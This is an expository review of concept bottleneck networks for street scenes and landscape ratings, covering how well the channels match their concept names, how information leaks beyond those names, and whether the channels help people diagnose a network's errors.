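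A channel might have a value of 1 on wheels, 0.5 on windows and 0 elsewhere, in images where wheels cover 1% of the pixels and windows 4%. Any threshold above 0.5 marks only the wheels and gives a perfect balanced IoU of 1. Below 0.5, the windows are marked too, and the balanced IoU falls to 0.58. The average is 0.79, so the channel's stability is (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58.

Losch and colleagues report these averages over their datasets:

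| Layer | After block 3 | After block 4 | After the pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Simple bottleneck | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Supervised bottleneck | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Unsupervised bottleneck | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

Supervision improves stability slightly after blocks 3 and 4 and not at all after the pyramid. The channels match their concepts only within a narrow range of thresholds. At lower thresholds, they also respond to other things. These weaker responses also reach the downstream layers, which is one way leakage could occur.

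Using a softmax to force the channels of a supervised bottleneck to compete did not solve the problem. It doubled the bottleneck's stability to 0.20 but cut its AUiC by two thirds, to 0.07.

### Letting the network choose the concepts

The very stable channels in the last row of the table come from an alternative design that needs no concept labels. Losch and colleagues again insert a 1×1 convolution, but they train it together with the downstream layers on the street-scene task alone. They want only one channel to be active at each location because they expect this to make each channel specialise in one kind of thing.

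Choosing the largest value would give the optimiser no useful gradient, so Losch and colleagues train with a softmax, which divides every score by a temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. They gradually lower T from 1 to 0.01 during training. If two channels have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 1, but at T = 0.01 the first channel gets more than 0.9999. After training, they set the winning channel to 1 and the others to 0.

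They also tried a penalty on entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many channels. To test whether either method concentrated the information in one channel, they replaced the softmax after training with a hard choice that kept only the channel with the highest value. With two parallel groups of 50 channels after block 4 of PSPNet, mIoU fell only from 75.8 to 75.5 for the annealed network, but from 76.0 to 25.8 for the network trained with the entropy penalty, which still relied on the smaller values.

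Many of the available channels never became active on the validation images. The table shows some of the annealed networks. A size of 2×50 means two parallel groups of 50 channels, with one winner in each group.

| Host and position | Size | Active channels | mIoU | Host without bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, block 4 | 1×50 | 18 | 72.4 | 77.6 |
| PSPNet, block 4 | 2×50 | 14 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
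| PSPNet, pyramid | 2×10 | 19 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| PSPNet, pyramid | 1×50 | 40 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| MS-OCRNet, block 4 | 2×10 | 11 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| MS-OCRNet, block 5 | 2×50 | 23 | 78.0 | 79.6 |

Losch and colleagues say that about 20 channels are enough to retain full performance. This slightly overstates the result, since the better networks with about that many channels lose around two points. Still, it is remarkable that so few on-off channels can replace thousands of continuous ones.

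Their alignment with the Cityscapes classes is also far higher, with AUiC rising from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 after block 4 and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the later positions. But the comparison does not always use the most accurate networks. For PSPNet, Losch and colleagues chose the 1×50 version after block 4, with an mIoU of 72.4, and the 2×10 version after the pyramid. The supervised bottleneck after block 4 scored 77.4, so the better alignment there came with a five-point loss in mIoU.

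The high stability follows largely from the design. If a channel can only be 0 or 1, every threshold between those values gives the same mask.

### Readable channels or an early answer

After block 5 of MS-OCRNet, separate unsupervised channels respond to roads, buildings, pedestrians, riders and two-wheelers, which are close to the classes that the network must output. Losch and colleagues had kept such concepts off the supervised list to avoid moving the segmentation task to an earlier layer, but the unsupervised bottleneck seems to move it there anyway.

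The restriction on the channels makes this outcome likely. A single group with 20 active channels can have only 20 states at a location, and the network must distinguish 19 classes. If one state stood for "wheel", the few layers after the bottleneck would have to determine whether the wheel belongs to a car, a bus or a bicycle.

The AUiC is higher for channels that behave this way, so even PSPNet's ordinary output layer, which doesn't explain the network's output, would score well. That layer has one channel per class and an mIoU of 77.6%. For any class that covers a small part of the image, balanced IoU is roughly halfway between the plain IoU and 1. If this held for every class, the average balanced IoU would be about 0.89 and the AUiC about 0.78, which is higher than for any of the bottlenecks. The AUiC would be somewhat lower in practice because some classes are large.

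Losch and colleagues found that the unsupervised channels after blocks 4 and 5 had much the same meanings, but the outlines were sharper after block 5. This suggests that the network has largely determined the classes by block 4 and then refines their boundaries. An engineer could use a bottleneck after block 4 to check whether a mistake was already present there.

If the network labels a traffic sign as a person, a "person" channel only repeats the error at an earlier stage without explaining it, while channels for skin, feet and metal could show what caused the error. Losch and colleagues conclude that unsupervised bottlenecks offer the greatest inspectability. That is true by their measure, but a less accurate "wheel" channel may be more useful for explaining a decision than an accurate "car" channel. Part channels as well aligned as the unsupervised ones would be ideal, but neither design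 achieved that.

Block 3 was difficult for both bottlenecks, and only the supervised one improved alignment there. Losch and colleagues suggest that a network may need to spread information over many channels this early in its processing.

### Attributes in landscapes

For SIAM, the landscape model with 33 attributes, Marcos and colleagues had to test whether detectors trained on SUN also worked on the ScenicOrNot photographs, which had no attribute labels. They picked ten photographs at random from each of the nine one-point intervals between ratings of 1 and 10, so ugly and beautiful places were both well represented. Four people then labelled these 90 photographs.

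The table gives the average precision of the attribute detectors.

| Model | 1,429 SUN test images | 90 landscape images |
|---|---|---|
| SIAM, trained jointly | 0.418 | 0.501 |
| SIAM, attribute detectors frozen | 0.331 | 0.449 |

The average agreement among the four annotators was 0.496, so Marcos and colleagues concluded that SIAM matched human agreement and that users could trust the bottleneck when interpreting each attribute's contribution to a rating.

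This conclusion goes too far. The paper does not explain how the agreement was calculated, and if it is, for example, a correlation between two people's answers, it is not on the same scale as average precision. Even if the two are comparable, low agreement is a poor standard for trust. If people reasonably disagree about whether a view is "rugged" or "dry", no detector can match everyone's labels, and a user cannot be sure what the channel's name means.

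The sample is also small. If an attribute appears in nine of the 90 images and a detector has a 50% chance of finding each one, the standard error of the share it finds is √(0.5×0.5/9), or about 0.17. Averaging over 33 attributes would reduce this to 0.03 if their errors were independent, but attributes such as "ocean" and "still water" share many of the same images. Average precision is not a simple share, but its uncertainty is probably similar. The difference between 0.501 and 0.496 is therefore too small to distinguish from sampling error.

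Ninety images are enough to show that the detectors did not fail completely on British landscapes. They also give some support to joint training, because both versions of SIAM were tested on the same images and the larger SUN test also favors joint training. But they cannot establish which of the 33 channels are reliable, because an average of 0.5 could come from mediocre detectors for every channel, or from excellent ones for water and snow and nearly useless ones for "dry".

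These labels describe whole images, so they also do not test the positions in SIAM's maps. Marcos and colleagues acknowledge that the maps often do not match the picture's contents well, and suggest training with outlined regions to improve them.

The gain from joint training has another possible explanation. During joint training, SIAM continued to learn from the SUN attribute labels, so the first stage may simply have ended too early. CSIB gives some reason to think so. Marcos and colleagues compared it with a network trained only on attributes and found an average precision of 0.601 for CSIB and 0.610 for the other network. Here, the rating task did not improve attribute detection, though it did little damage. (CSIB's 0.601 covers all 102 SUN attributes, so it is not comparable with SIAM's 0.418 for 33 of them.)

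Those results are for SUN images. Marcos and colleagues had no labels for the 102 attributes on ScenicOrNot photographs, so they mapped where in Great Britain CSIB's attribute groups were most active and compared this with a 2012 land-cover map. Groups with mountain attributes were most active over bare soil and rock, groups with man-made attributes in cities, and groups with water activities along the coast and in the lakes of the northwest. The pattern is plausible and covers far more photographs than the 90 labelled ones, but it is a weak test of individual channels, because a "climbing" channel that responded to any bare hillside, climbable or not, would produce much the same map.

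## Whether the channels carry more than their names say

A channel can match its name perfectly and still give the later layers information that the name does not describe. Leakage is the part of this extra information that helps with the final task.

Suppose a street-scene bottleneck has only two channels, "cloud" and "crosswalk", and a score above 0 means that the concept is present.

| Location | Cloud score | Crosswalk score | Difference d |
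|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| Tree | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bare road | −6 | −1 | −5 |

Both detectors correctly find neither concept at any of these locations, so someone who reads the channels by their names learns only that there is no cloud and no crosswalk. But if the next layer uses d as the score for sky, −d for road and a constant 1 for tree, the highest score gives the correct class at all three locations. The bottleneck therefore encodes "tree", which neither name implies. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a clear sky looks more like a cloud than a road does, so a cloud detector will tend to give it a higher score.

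### The missing premise

The argument for semantic bottlenecks in 2019 had roughly this form:

1. The output depends only on the bottleneck's channels.
2. Each channel has the name of a concept that people understand.
3. Therefore, the names explain the output.

Losch and colleagues concluded that an engineer could see what a prediction was based on, and Marcos and colleagues concluded that the explanation contained all the information used. The first premise is true by construction, and the second is true to the extent that the channels match their concepts. Both hold in the example above, yet the names don't explain how the network recognises a tree. The conclusion also requires that the values contain no useful information beyond what the names describe. The numbers in the 33 attribute maps do contain all the information used, as Marcos and colleagues claimed, but the 33 attribute names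 may not.

In all the early networks with named concepts, each channel passed on more than whether its concept was present. The street-scene networks and SIAM passed on raw scores, and ScenarioNet passed on values between 0 and 1. This makes the further premise much harder to defend.

### Raw scores and probabilities

When Losch and colleagues passed the raw scores after the pyramid through a softmax, mIoU fell from 74.7 to 43.0. They did not investigate the cause.

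One possible cause is that the network had relied on side information in the raw scores. If three parts have scores of 5, −2 and −4, the softmax turns them into about 0.9990, 0.0009 and 0.0001. The gap of 2 between the two absent parts shrinks to 0.0008. If that gap had helped to identify the class, it would now be hard for the downstream layers to use.

In principle, however, the softmax removes only the overall level of the scores in each group, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ by the same amounts as the raw scores. That level can indicate that a location contains none of the listed parts. The list has no channel for "none of these parts", and the probabilities must add up to 1 even on a bare road, so scores of −5 for all 59 parts give the same probabilities as scores of 5 for all of them. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing information about the absence of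 listed parts, which the channel names do cover.

The other possible cause is poor optimisation. The downstream layers would need very large weights to make use of a difference of 0.0008, but Losch and colleagues trained them with weight decay, which penalises large weights. They also report only one run of each version.

The unsupervised bottleneck suggests that the problem is not purely technical. It was trained with a softmax in the same position and reached 77.5 with a single active channel per location, so downstream layers can learn from such inputs. But its channels were learned on the street-scene task, whereas the named detectors were trained on other photographs and kept frozen. The parts and materials these detectors find are probably not enough to identify the street classes, and finer differences in the raw scores probably made up for this. Passing on log probabilities would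 be a simple check, because it would restore the differences between scores but not their overall level.

### Concepts that do not belong in a street

Losch and colleagues also tested whether it matters which concepts the bottleneck contains. In the 2021 version of this experiment, they hand-picked between 6 and 86 concepts relevant to streets and compared them with concepts drawn at random from the other 291 in Broden+. The relevant concepts gave higher pixel accuracy when there were few of them. In 2019, they had found that the difference was "negligible" from 86 concepts onwards, and they suspected that a set of that size was "over complete".

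This suggests leakage more directly than the softmax result does. The irrelevant concepts include parts of furniture and animals, such as the arm of a sofa. Sofa arms are absent from almost every street, so a channel that encoded only their presence would have nearly the same value everywhere and be useless for segmentation. If the channel helps, it does so through false alarms or variation among low scores.

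Such channels can work because each detector computes a weighted sum of the host network's 4,096 values at a location. If, for example, these values vary mainly along 50 independent directions in street scenes, then 86 different weighted sums are like 86 equations with 50 unknowns. These are generally enough to recover all 50, regardless of the detectors' names.

Losch and colleagues report only pixel accuracy for this experiment, so the network with irrelevant concepts may have done much worse on classes that cover few pixels. The result also shows only that a network can work without channels named for relevant concepts. A network that has such channels might still rely mostly on what their names describe.

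### Frozen and jointly trained detectors

In the landscape models, training on the final task can change the attribute detectors, which is another way leakage can arise. Marcos and colleagues compared SIAM with a version whose detectors stayed frozen while the model learned the ratings, and they later reported one figure from such a comparison for CSIB.

| Model and measure | Frozen detectors | Joint training | Ordinary network |
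|---|---|---|---|
| SIAM, root mean square error | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.987 |
| SIAM, Kendall's τ | 0.496 | 0.607 | 0.640 |
| SIAM on 90 labelled landscapes, error | 1.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| SIAM on 90 labelled landscapes, τ | 0.526 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| CSIB, τ | 0.468 | 0.609 | 0.645 |

In all three comparisons of τ, joint training closes between 77% and 80% of the gap to the ordinary network. Some of this gain may come from detectors trained on SUN photographs adapting to British landscapes while still detecting what their names say. But the "rugged" channel could also have learned to respond more strongly to beautiful rugged places than to ugly ones, which would improve the ratings without making the channel better at detecting ruggedness.

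The comparison for CSIB is harder to interpret. Its final weights start at zero, so the model must have had some training on ratings to reach a τ of 0.468, but the paper does not describe that training. If the attribute groups were also fixed at that point, part of the later gain came from better groups rather than changes in the detectors.

Marcos and colleagues report that joint training also raised the average precision of SIAM's attribute detectors on SUN, from 0.331 to 0.418. This rules out the worst case, in which the rating task turns the attribute channels into general beauty detectors that no longer find their attributes. It is also consistent with the innocent explanation that the ratings improved because the detectors did.

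High average precision does not rule out leakage, because it depends only on how images with an attribute rank against images without it. Suppose four landscapes contain no metal and have "metal" scores of −5, −4, −3 and −2, while every image with metal scores higher. The average precision is a perfect 1 regardless of which landscape has which score. But if the most beautiful landscape has the lowest score and the ugliest has the highest, the channel also ranks the four by beauty. "Metal" has a negative weight in SIAM, so this ranking directly affects the rating. Marcos and colleagues could have tested for this by rounding each attribute to present or absent before computing the rating, but they do not report doing so.

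### An explanation with a remainder

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) took ordinary scene classifiers and split the evidence for each decision into named concepts and an unnamed remainder.

They first trained a linear detector for each of 660 objects and parts on the classifier's last convolutional layer. The classifier has a list of weights w for each scene class, and they approximated it by a sum of the detectors' weight lists:

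w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r.

Here qᵢ is the normalised weight list of concept i, sᵢ is a positive coefficient and r is the residual, the part of w that the chosen concepts cannot reproduce. The method adds concepts one at a time, each time picking the one that makes r smallest. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so the class score of an image splits the same way. If a is the list of the image's averaged channel values, concept i contributes sᵢ(qᵢ·a) to the score and the residual contributes r·a.

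For one living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, with a residual of 40.2%. For a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 20.99%, six other concepts, including "palm", "tail" and "sheep", each contributed 3% to 8%, and the residual was 45.97%. Both residuals are below the mean of 65.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the concepts left most of that network's behaviour unexplained. They added that even a huge dictionary might not bring the residual to zero, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept.

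SIAM uses a similar sum but allows no residual. If an ordinary network bases much of its decision on unnamed evidence, forcing everything through named channels may reduce its accuracy, teach it to use the named concepts better, or lead it to encode the unnamed evidence in the channel values. SIAM lost accuracy with frozen detectors and recovered most of it with joint training, but the reported results don't show how much of the recovery came from using the named concepts better and how much from encoding unnamed evidence.

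The 65.9% describes a network that was not trained to use concepts, so it does not estimate how much leaks in a bottleneck. The method also makes the residual larger by keeping explanations short and excluding negative coefficients. The named shares can include leakage too, because they are based on continuous scores. In one case, "airplane" contributed to a network's correct identification of a crosswalk. Still, someone who sees "residual: 46%" knows that the explanation is incomplete, and SIAM provides no such warning.

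### One concept does the work of ten

In 2021, two groups showed experimentally that concept bottlenecks leak. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues predicted arthritis severity from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts. They reasoned that a bottleneck with a single concept should do no better than a model given the concept's true value. The table gives the root mean square error, with the range over the ten concepts in the middle column.

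| What the final step uses | One concept | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Predicted values, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predicted values, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predicted values, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

In independent training, the final step learns from true concept values and receives predicted ones only when the model is used. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of already trained detectors, as in the street-scene networks. With joint training, the best single channel did almost as well as all ten together, so it must have carried information about much more than its own concept.

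Margeloiu and colleagues' sequential model also had a lower error than the true concept in nine of the ten cases, and the same error in the tenth. The differences are small, but they agree with what Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. These results count against Margeloiu and colleagues' view that sequential training avoids the problem because its detectors are trained without the final task.

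Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing all the fours and fives from the dataset. Both concepts were therefore false for every image. They then froze the detectors and trained a second network to decide whether the digit was odd or even from the two probabilities the detectors produced. Half of the digits were odd, so a network given the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69%.

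This works because the "4" detector's probability depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a four than others, so the probability indicates where the image lies along one of the main directions in which digits vary. The "4" output correlated at −0.72 with the most important of these directions, and that direction alone distinguished odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

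Mahinpei and colleagues name the 2019 street-scene network among the designs of this kind, and their result weakens its main safeguard, the freezing of the detectors. Freezing stops the street-scene task from adding information to the channels, but the downstream layers can still use any incidental information in the detectors' scores. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked more as their number grew, which resembles Losch and colleagues' result with irrelevant concepts.

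A missing concept makes leakage worse. One toy task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, using a bottleneck with channels for only two of them. Knowing only the signs of those two numbers allows an area under the curve (AUC) of at most 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Adding an unnamed third channel did not reliably help, because the network did not consistently put the information about the missing number there. The concept lists for street scenes and landscapes surely have similar gaps, since they omit traffic-sign parts and the charm of an old tram.

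### Measuring and reducing leakage

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to present or absent. Havasi and colleagues (2022) introduced such hard bottlenecks, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding would make all three rows of the cloud and crosswalk table identical, but it tends to reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that even a modest number of random on-off concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data.

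Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score for each channel:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer y. The score compares the information about y in the predicted concept ĉᵢ with that in the true concept cᵢ. In the digit example, the true concepts contain no information about whether the digit is odd or even, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. An accuracy of 69% means that the two channels together provide at least 0.11 bits, all of it leakage. A second score, ICL, similarly measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

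Parisini and colleagues also showed that a network can predict concepts accurately and still rely on extra information in the concept values. They trained two bottlenecks on images of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one network lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. The second network had relied on small differences in the predicted values that did not affect whether a concept counted as present. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

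They trace leakage to four main causes: weak training on the concepts, values more expressive than the labels, missing concepts, and a final step too simple for the task. SIAM is exposed to at least three. It passes on raw scores although its labels are yes or no, it has only 33 attributes, and its final step adds up the scores although an attribute's effect may depend on context.

CTL measures each channel separately, so it can miss information that appears only when channels are combined. A model can also score low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. This is why a design called ECBM has a CTL of only 0.002 in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck.

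Other tests compare how well classifiers do with predicted and true concept values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values, and repeats this as it adds more concepts. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better, those values contain leaked information.

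*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test similar to the one with irrelevant concepts. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrains the model. A network that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on one of the two image datasets and 1% on the other. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage, while a bottleneck built without human concept labels leaked strongly.

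### Whether leakage is always harmful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that networks usually need some leakage to be accurate, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier leaves out "scales", for example, a network without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the network stays accurate and still responds correctly when a person supplies true concept values, and it proposes training networks directly to meet both conditions.

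This is a reasonable standard for a tool that people correct as they use it, but it is less suitable for the 2019 claim that an engineer can see what a prediction is based on. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse what determines the network's prediction with what determines the correct answer. A hard bottleneck that lacks "scales" may misclassify a lizard, but the concepts it marked as present or absent still fully explain the wrong answer.

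### What nobody has tested

No one seems to have applied tests designed to detect leakage to segmentation or scene recognition. Margeloiu and colleagues used knee x-rays and bird images, Mahinpei and colleagues used digits and toy data, and Parisini and colleagues used synthetic data and images of birds and skin lesions. For street scenes and landscapes, the evidence still comes from the softmax, the irrelevant concepts and the frozen detectors, which Losch, Marcos and their colleagues did not set up as tests of leakage. ScenarioNet's last training stage also lets the scene task change the concept values, but even this indirect evidence is missing for that model.

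Most of the scores are hard to compute because they require concept labels on the images of the final task, and these exist for only 100 street scenes and 90 landscapes. The shuffling test doesn't need those labels. Someone could shuffle the part and material labels in Broden+, retrain the detectors and the downstream layers, and see how much of the 74.7 mIoU remains.

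## What the channels revealed about errors

A bottleneck whose channels leak or match their names poorly could still be useful if it helps people deal with a network's mistakes. An engineer who knows an output is wrong might use the channels to find out why. A person or a simple program might also use them to detect that an output is wrong. This second use matters more in traffic, where nobody supplies the correct answer.

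### Grouping the errors in street scenes

In 2019, Losch and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors of PSPNet with the 70-concept bottleneck after the pyramid. They hoped to use such patterns to build simple fail-safe systems that prevent misclassifications while the network is running. Each output depends on nine neighbouring locations with similar values, so they averaged these values, turning each sample into a list of 70 numbers.

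The samples came from the 500 validation images and the 20,000 coarsely labelled training images, without object borders and very small patches of error. The clustering worked in three steps:

1. Start with every sample as a cluster of its own.
2. Repeatedly merge the two clusters whose union increases the spread within clusters the least, until only one cluster is left.
3. Go back down the resulting tree from the top, splitting clusters until each has at most 150 samples and at least 90% of them have the same type of outcome, such as a correct label.

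They chose these limits because the resulting error clusters looked most coherent to them. They then compared each error cluster with the nearest cluster of correctly labelled samples from the true class. When the network mistakes a person for a car, for example, the correct cluster shows what the channels look like when it recognises a person.

### Beacons, parked cars and doorways

Losch and colleagues describe three patterns of error. The table gives an example of each, with the network's confidence in three samples, measured as the gap between the two highest class probabilities.

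| Pattern | Example | Channels | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread features | Construction beacon labelled as a person | "Skin", "foot" and "leg" high | 0.930, 0.956, 0.989 |
| Conflicting evidence | Person between cars labelled as a car | Person parts high, car parts higher | 0.957, 0.967, 0.993 |
| Missing evidence | Person in a doorway labelled as a building | "Leg", "torso" and "foot" low | 0.110, 0.989, 0.996 |

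The network was almost certain of its answer in eight of these nine samples, so its own confidence would not have warned anyone.

The "skin" channel was more than four standard deviations above its average on the beacons, probably because of their colour. This is less extreme than it sounds, because skin is rare in street scenes. If skin covered 1% of locations, a perfect channel (1 on skin and 0 elsewhere) would have a standard deviation of √(0.01×0.99), or about 0.1, so real skin would be about ten standard deviations above the average. The beacons look more like skin than most of the street does, but not necessarily as much as a face does. The diagnosis is still useful, because it suggests training the skin detector on pictures of beacons. In a similar error, a person's shadow on the road produced a high value for "foot" and was labelled "person".

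In the conflicting cases, Losch and colleagues think evidence from the surroundings outweighed the evidence for the person. This is plausible when the bottleneck comes after the pyramid, because half of the detectors' input then consists of averages over larger regions. Evidence was missing mostly in dark or blurry places, but the person in the doorway was clearly visible. That error must have arisen in or before the bottleneck, because the detectors did not find the legs.

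The channels therefore help locate an error within the network, but they are less helpful for noticing one, at least with the beacons, whose channel values look like a person's. Someone would have to compare the high "skin" value with the photograph to see that anything was wrong.

### How general the patterns are

The clusters cover very few images. Losch and colleagues report these averages for three classes, leaving out clusters of one or two samples:

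| Class | Error samples | Error clusters | Samples per cluster | Images per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 36,326 | 1,105 | 31.9 | 1.3 |
| Car | 169,116 | 2,833 | 59.1 | 1.4 |
| Bicycle | 39,240 | 855 | 45.1 | 1.3 |

If the clusters average 1.3 images each, at least about 70% of them must come from a single image, since every other cluster covers at least two. A typical cluster is probably one misread object in one photograph, sampled at many neighbouring locations. The beacon cluster has 41 samples from three images, which is little evidence of a general problem with beacons. The cluster of people between cars is broader, with 101 samples from nine images.

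The method also splits up the errors, because each cluster holds at most 150 samples. The car errors would need at least 1,128 clusters even if they all had the same cause. The low number of images per cluster therefore doesn't prove that every error is unique. Taking one sample per misread object would have better shown which mistakes recur.

Losch and colleagues did not report how many errors fit each of the three patterns. They also did not test whether a rule based on a cluster, such as distrusting the label "person" when "skin" is high but "head" is low, would catch errors in new images. In their 2021 version, they concentrated on alignment scores instead.

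### Predicting when the network is right

Losch and colleagues tested a program that estimates confidence from the channels. For each class, they trained a small classifier to predict whether the class is present at a location from the same 630 bottleneck values that the network's final layers use. They trained it on the coarsely labelled images but left out pixels the network had labelled wrongly. When the network labels a pixel as "car", for example, the car classifier's output serves as the confidence in that label.

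Ranking all validation pixels by this confidence showed that 76.3% of them could be assessed with 99% accuracy. The network labels 94.7% of all pixels correctly, so 5.3% are wrong. If the 76.3% are the most confident pixels, their errors make up only 0.8% of all pixels, and the other 4.5 percentage points must be among the remaining 23.7%. Flagging these remaining pixels as doubtful would catch about 85% of the errors, but about four out of five flagged pixels would be correct.

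This is a reasonable result, but the softmax margin, the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities, did slightly better. That margin is also computed from the 630 bottleneck values, so it is no surprise that they contain information about when the network is right. The experiment gives no evidence that naming the channels made errors easier to detect. A fairer test of the names would have been to train the same classifiers on the unnamed channels of an ordinary network.

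An engineer also cannot tell from the classifier's confidence value which part or material made a label doubtful. The better version of the classifier has a hidden layer of 350 units, and therefore 220,500 weights between the channels and that layer for each class. Losch and colleagues also tried a linear version, which would be easier to interpret.

The classifiers may be more useful for finding gaps in the concept list. They ranked pixels better for classes with closely related concepts, such as cars, than for classes without them, such as traffic signs. But many of the classes with related concepts are also common, which may have made them easier to learn.

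They probably also miss errors caused by misread features. They were trained only on correctly labelled pixels, so a beacon whose channel values resemble a person's would probably get high confidence.

### A rule for traffic signs

A much simpler program can detect some errors if the valid combinations of concepts are known. *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) describes a network that predicts attributes of traffic signs in groups, one of which is colour. The program takes the strongest attribute in each group and checks whether the combination belongs to a real sign.

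The network sometimes confused "no overtaking" with "end of no overtaking". In two such images, "red" was the strongest colour, and the combination of attributes matched no valid sign, so the program could discard the prediction. The camera lens had caused red fringes in these images, and such fringes were mostly absent from the training images. The attributes thus also suggested a way to reduce the error, by adding such fringes to the training images.

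This works because traffic signs have fixed designs. Listing the valid combinations would be much harder for a person in a street, whose legs may be behind a car and whose face may be turned away. The rule would also miss a sign whose attributes were wrong but matched those of another sign.

### Landscape errors with and without a name

Marcos and colleagues examined test images on which SIAM's rating differed most from an ordinary ResNet-50's. For each image, they displayed the eight attribute maps that contributed most to SIAM's rating.

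Some rating errors came from mislabeled attributes. SIAM labeled a reflection in water as a road in one picture and the top of a phone booth as a road in another, which lowered both ratings. In a third, it labeled a reflection on a lake as ice, which raised the rating. A user who sees "road" marked on the water can tell that the rating is probably too low. An ordinary heatmap would show that the water affected the rating, but not that the network had mislabeled it.

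In other cases, the attributes were reasonable but the rating was still wrong. SIAM detected "metal" and "transport" in a picture of a vintage tram, but had no attribute for the tram's charm. It had the same problem with a picture of a pleasant boat. In a picture of a landfill, the positive contributions of "rugged" and "mountain" outweighed the evidence of dirt.

Better detectors would not solve this problem. If the channels carried only what their names describe, a vintage tram and an ugly goods train with the same values for all 33 attributes would get the same rating. A user can't tell from the list of attributes that anything is missing and has to notice it from the picture. Marcos and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of attributes may not be enough and suggest looking for a way to discover useful new ones.

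CSIB makes similar mistakes even with 102 attributes. Marcos and colleagues describe a picture of a boat that CSIB rated too low because of its man-made and transport-related attributes, and a picture with graffiti that it rated too high because of "rugged" and "climbing". They point out that no attribute covers the graffiti or the narrow view.

| Picture | Average human rating | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
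|---|---|---|
| Boat | 7.17 | 3.66 |
| Graffiti | 2.11 | 6.65 |

But the ordinary network, which is not limited to the 102 attributes, also got both pictures badly wrong. CSIB's groups explain how it produced its ratings, but the absence of "graffiti" from the list may not have caused the error. Adding the word might have changed little without more training pictures of graffiti.

Both landscape studies show only a few selected examples. They do not report what share of the errors came from wrong attributes and what share from missing ones.

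CSIB's explanations are at least quicker to check. Marcos and colleagues gradually removed the smaller contributions from both models and found that SIAM needed many more attributes to reach the same Kendall's τ. CSIB's short list is also complete, because the rating uses only the selected groups, whereas SIAM's eight displayed maps leave out the other 25. Marcos and colleagues argue that people prefer explanations with fewer "cognitive chunks" (separate pieces of information to keep in mind), but did not test this.

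### Whether people can find the errors

Losch and colleagues did not run a user study of their 2019 street-scene network, nor did Marcos and colleagues for SIAM or CSIB. Daniels and Metaxas claimed in 2018 that people could use ScenarioNet's scenarios to debug wrong decisions, but their worked example was a correctly classified dining room. The later user test also used only scenes the network had classified correctly.

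The best early evidence comes from Bucher and colleagues' text bottleneck, in which a classifier uses only a generated caption and ten questions and answers to identify which of 80 kinds of object are in an image. Its mean average precision rose from 56.0% to 72.2% when people wrote the captions and answers, so many of the errors seem to come from inaccurate generated text rather than the use of text itself.

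In their user study, Bucher and colleagues showed 1,000 test images and the generated text to an unreported number of people. For each label, participants judged whether the text omitted the object, mentioned it when it was absent, or made the correct answer possible. The researchers compared these judgments with the classifier's errors and also trained a simple program to predict those errors.

| | People | Program |
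|---|---|---|
| Missed objects correctly flagged, out of 614 | 308 | 250 |
| All objects flagged as missed | 379 | 490 |
| Invented objects correctly flagged, out of 588 | 213 | 180 |
| All objects flagged as invented | 485 | 530 |

People found half of the missed objects and 36% of the invented ones, or 43% of all errors. Their precision was 81% for missed objects and 44% for invented ones, far better than guessing, since only 1,202 of the 80,000 label decisions (1.5%) were wrong. Bucher and colleagues conclude that people found half of the failures with a precision of about 60%, but people found half only of the missed objects.

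Some disagreement is expected even if people read the text perfectly. For example, if the text leaves out a horse but mentions a rider and a saddle, the classifier may still predict "horse", and a user who flagged the horse as missed would be wrong. The study therefore tests how well people can predict the classifier's errors from the text, which is close to what a user needs.
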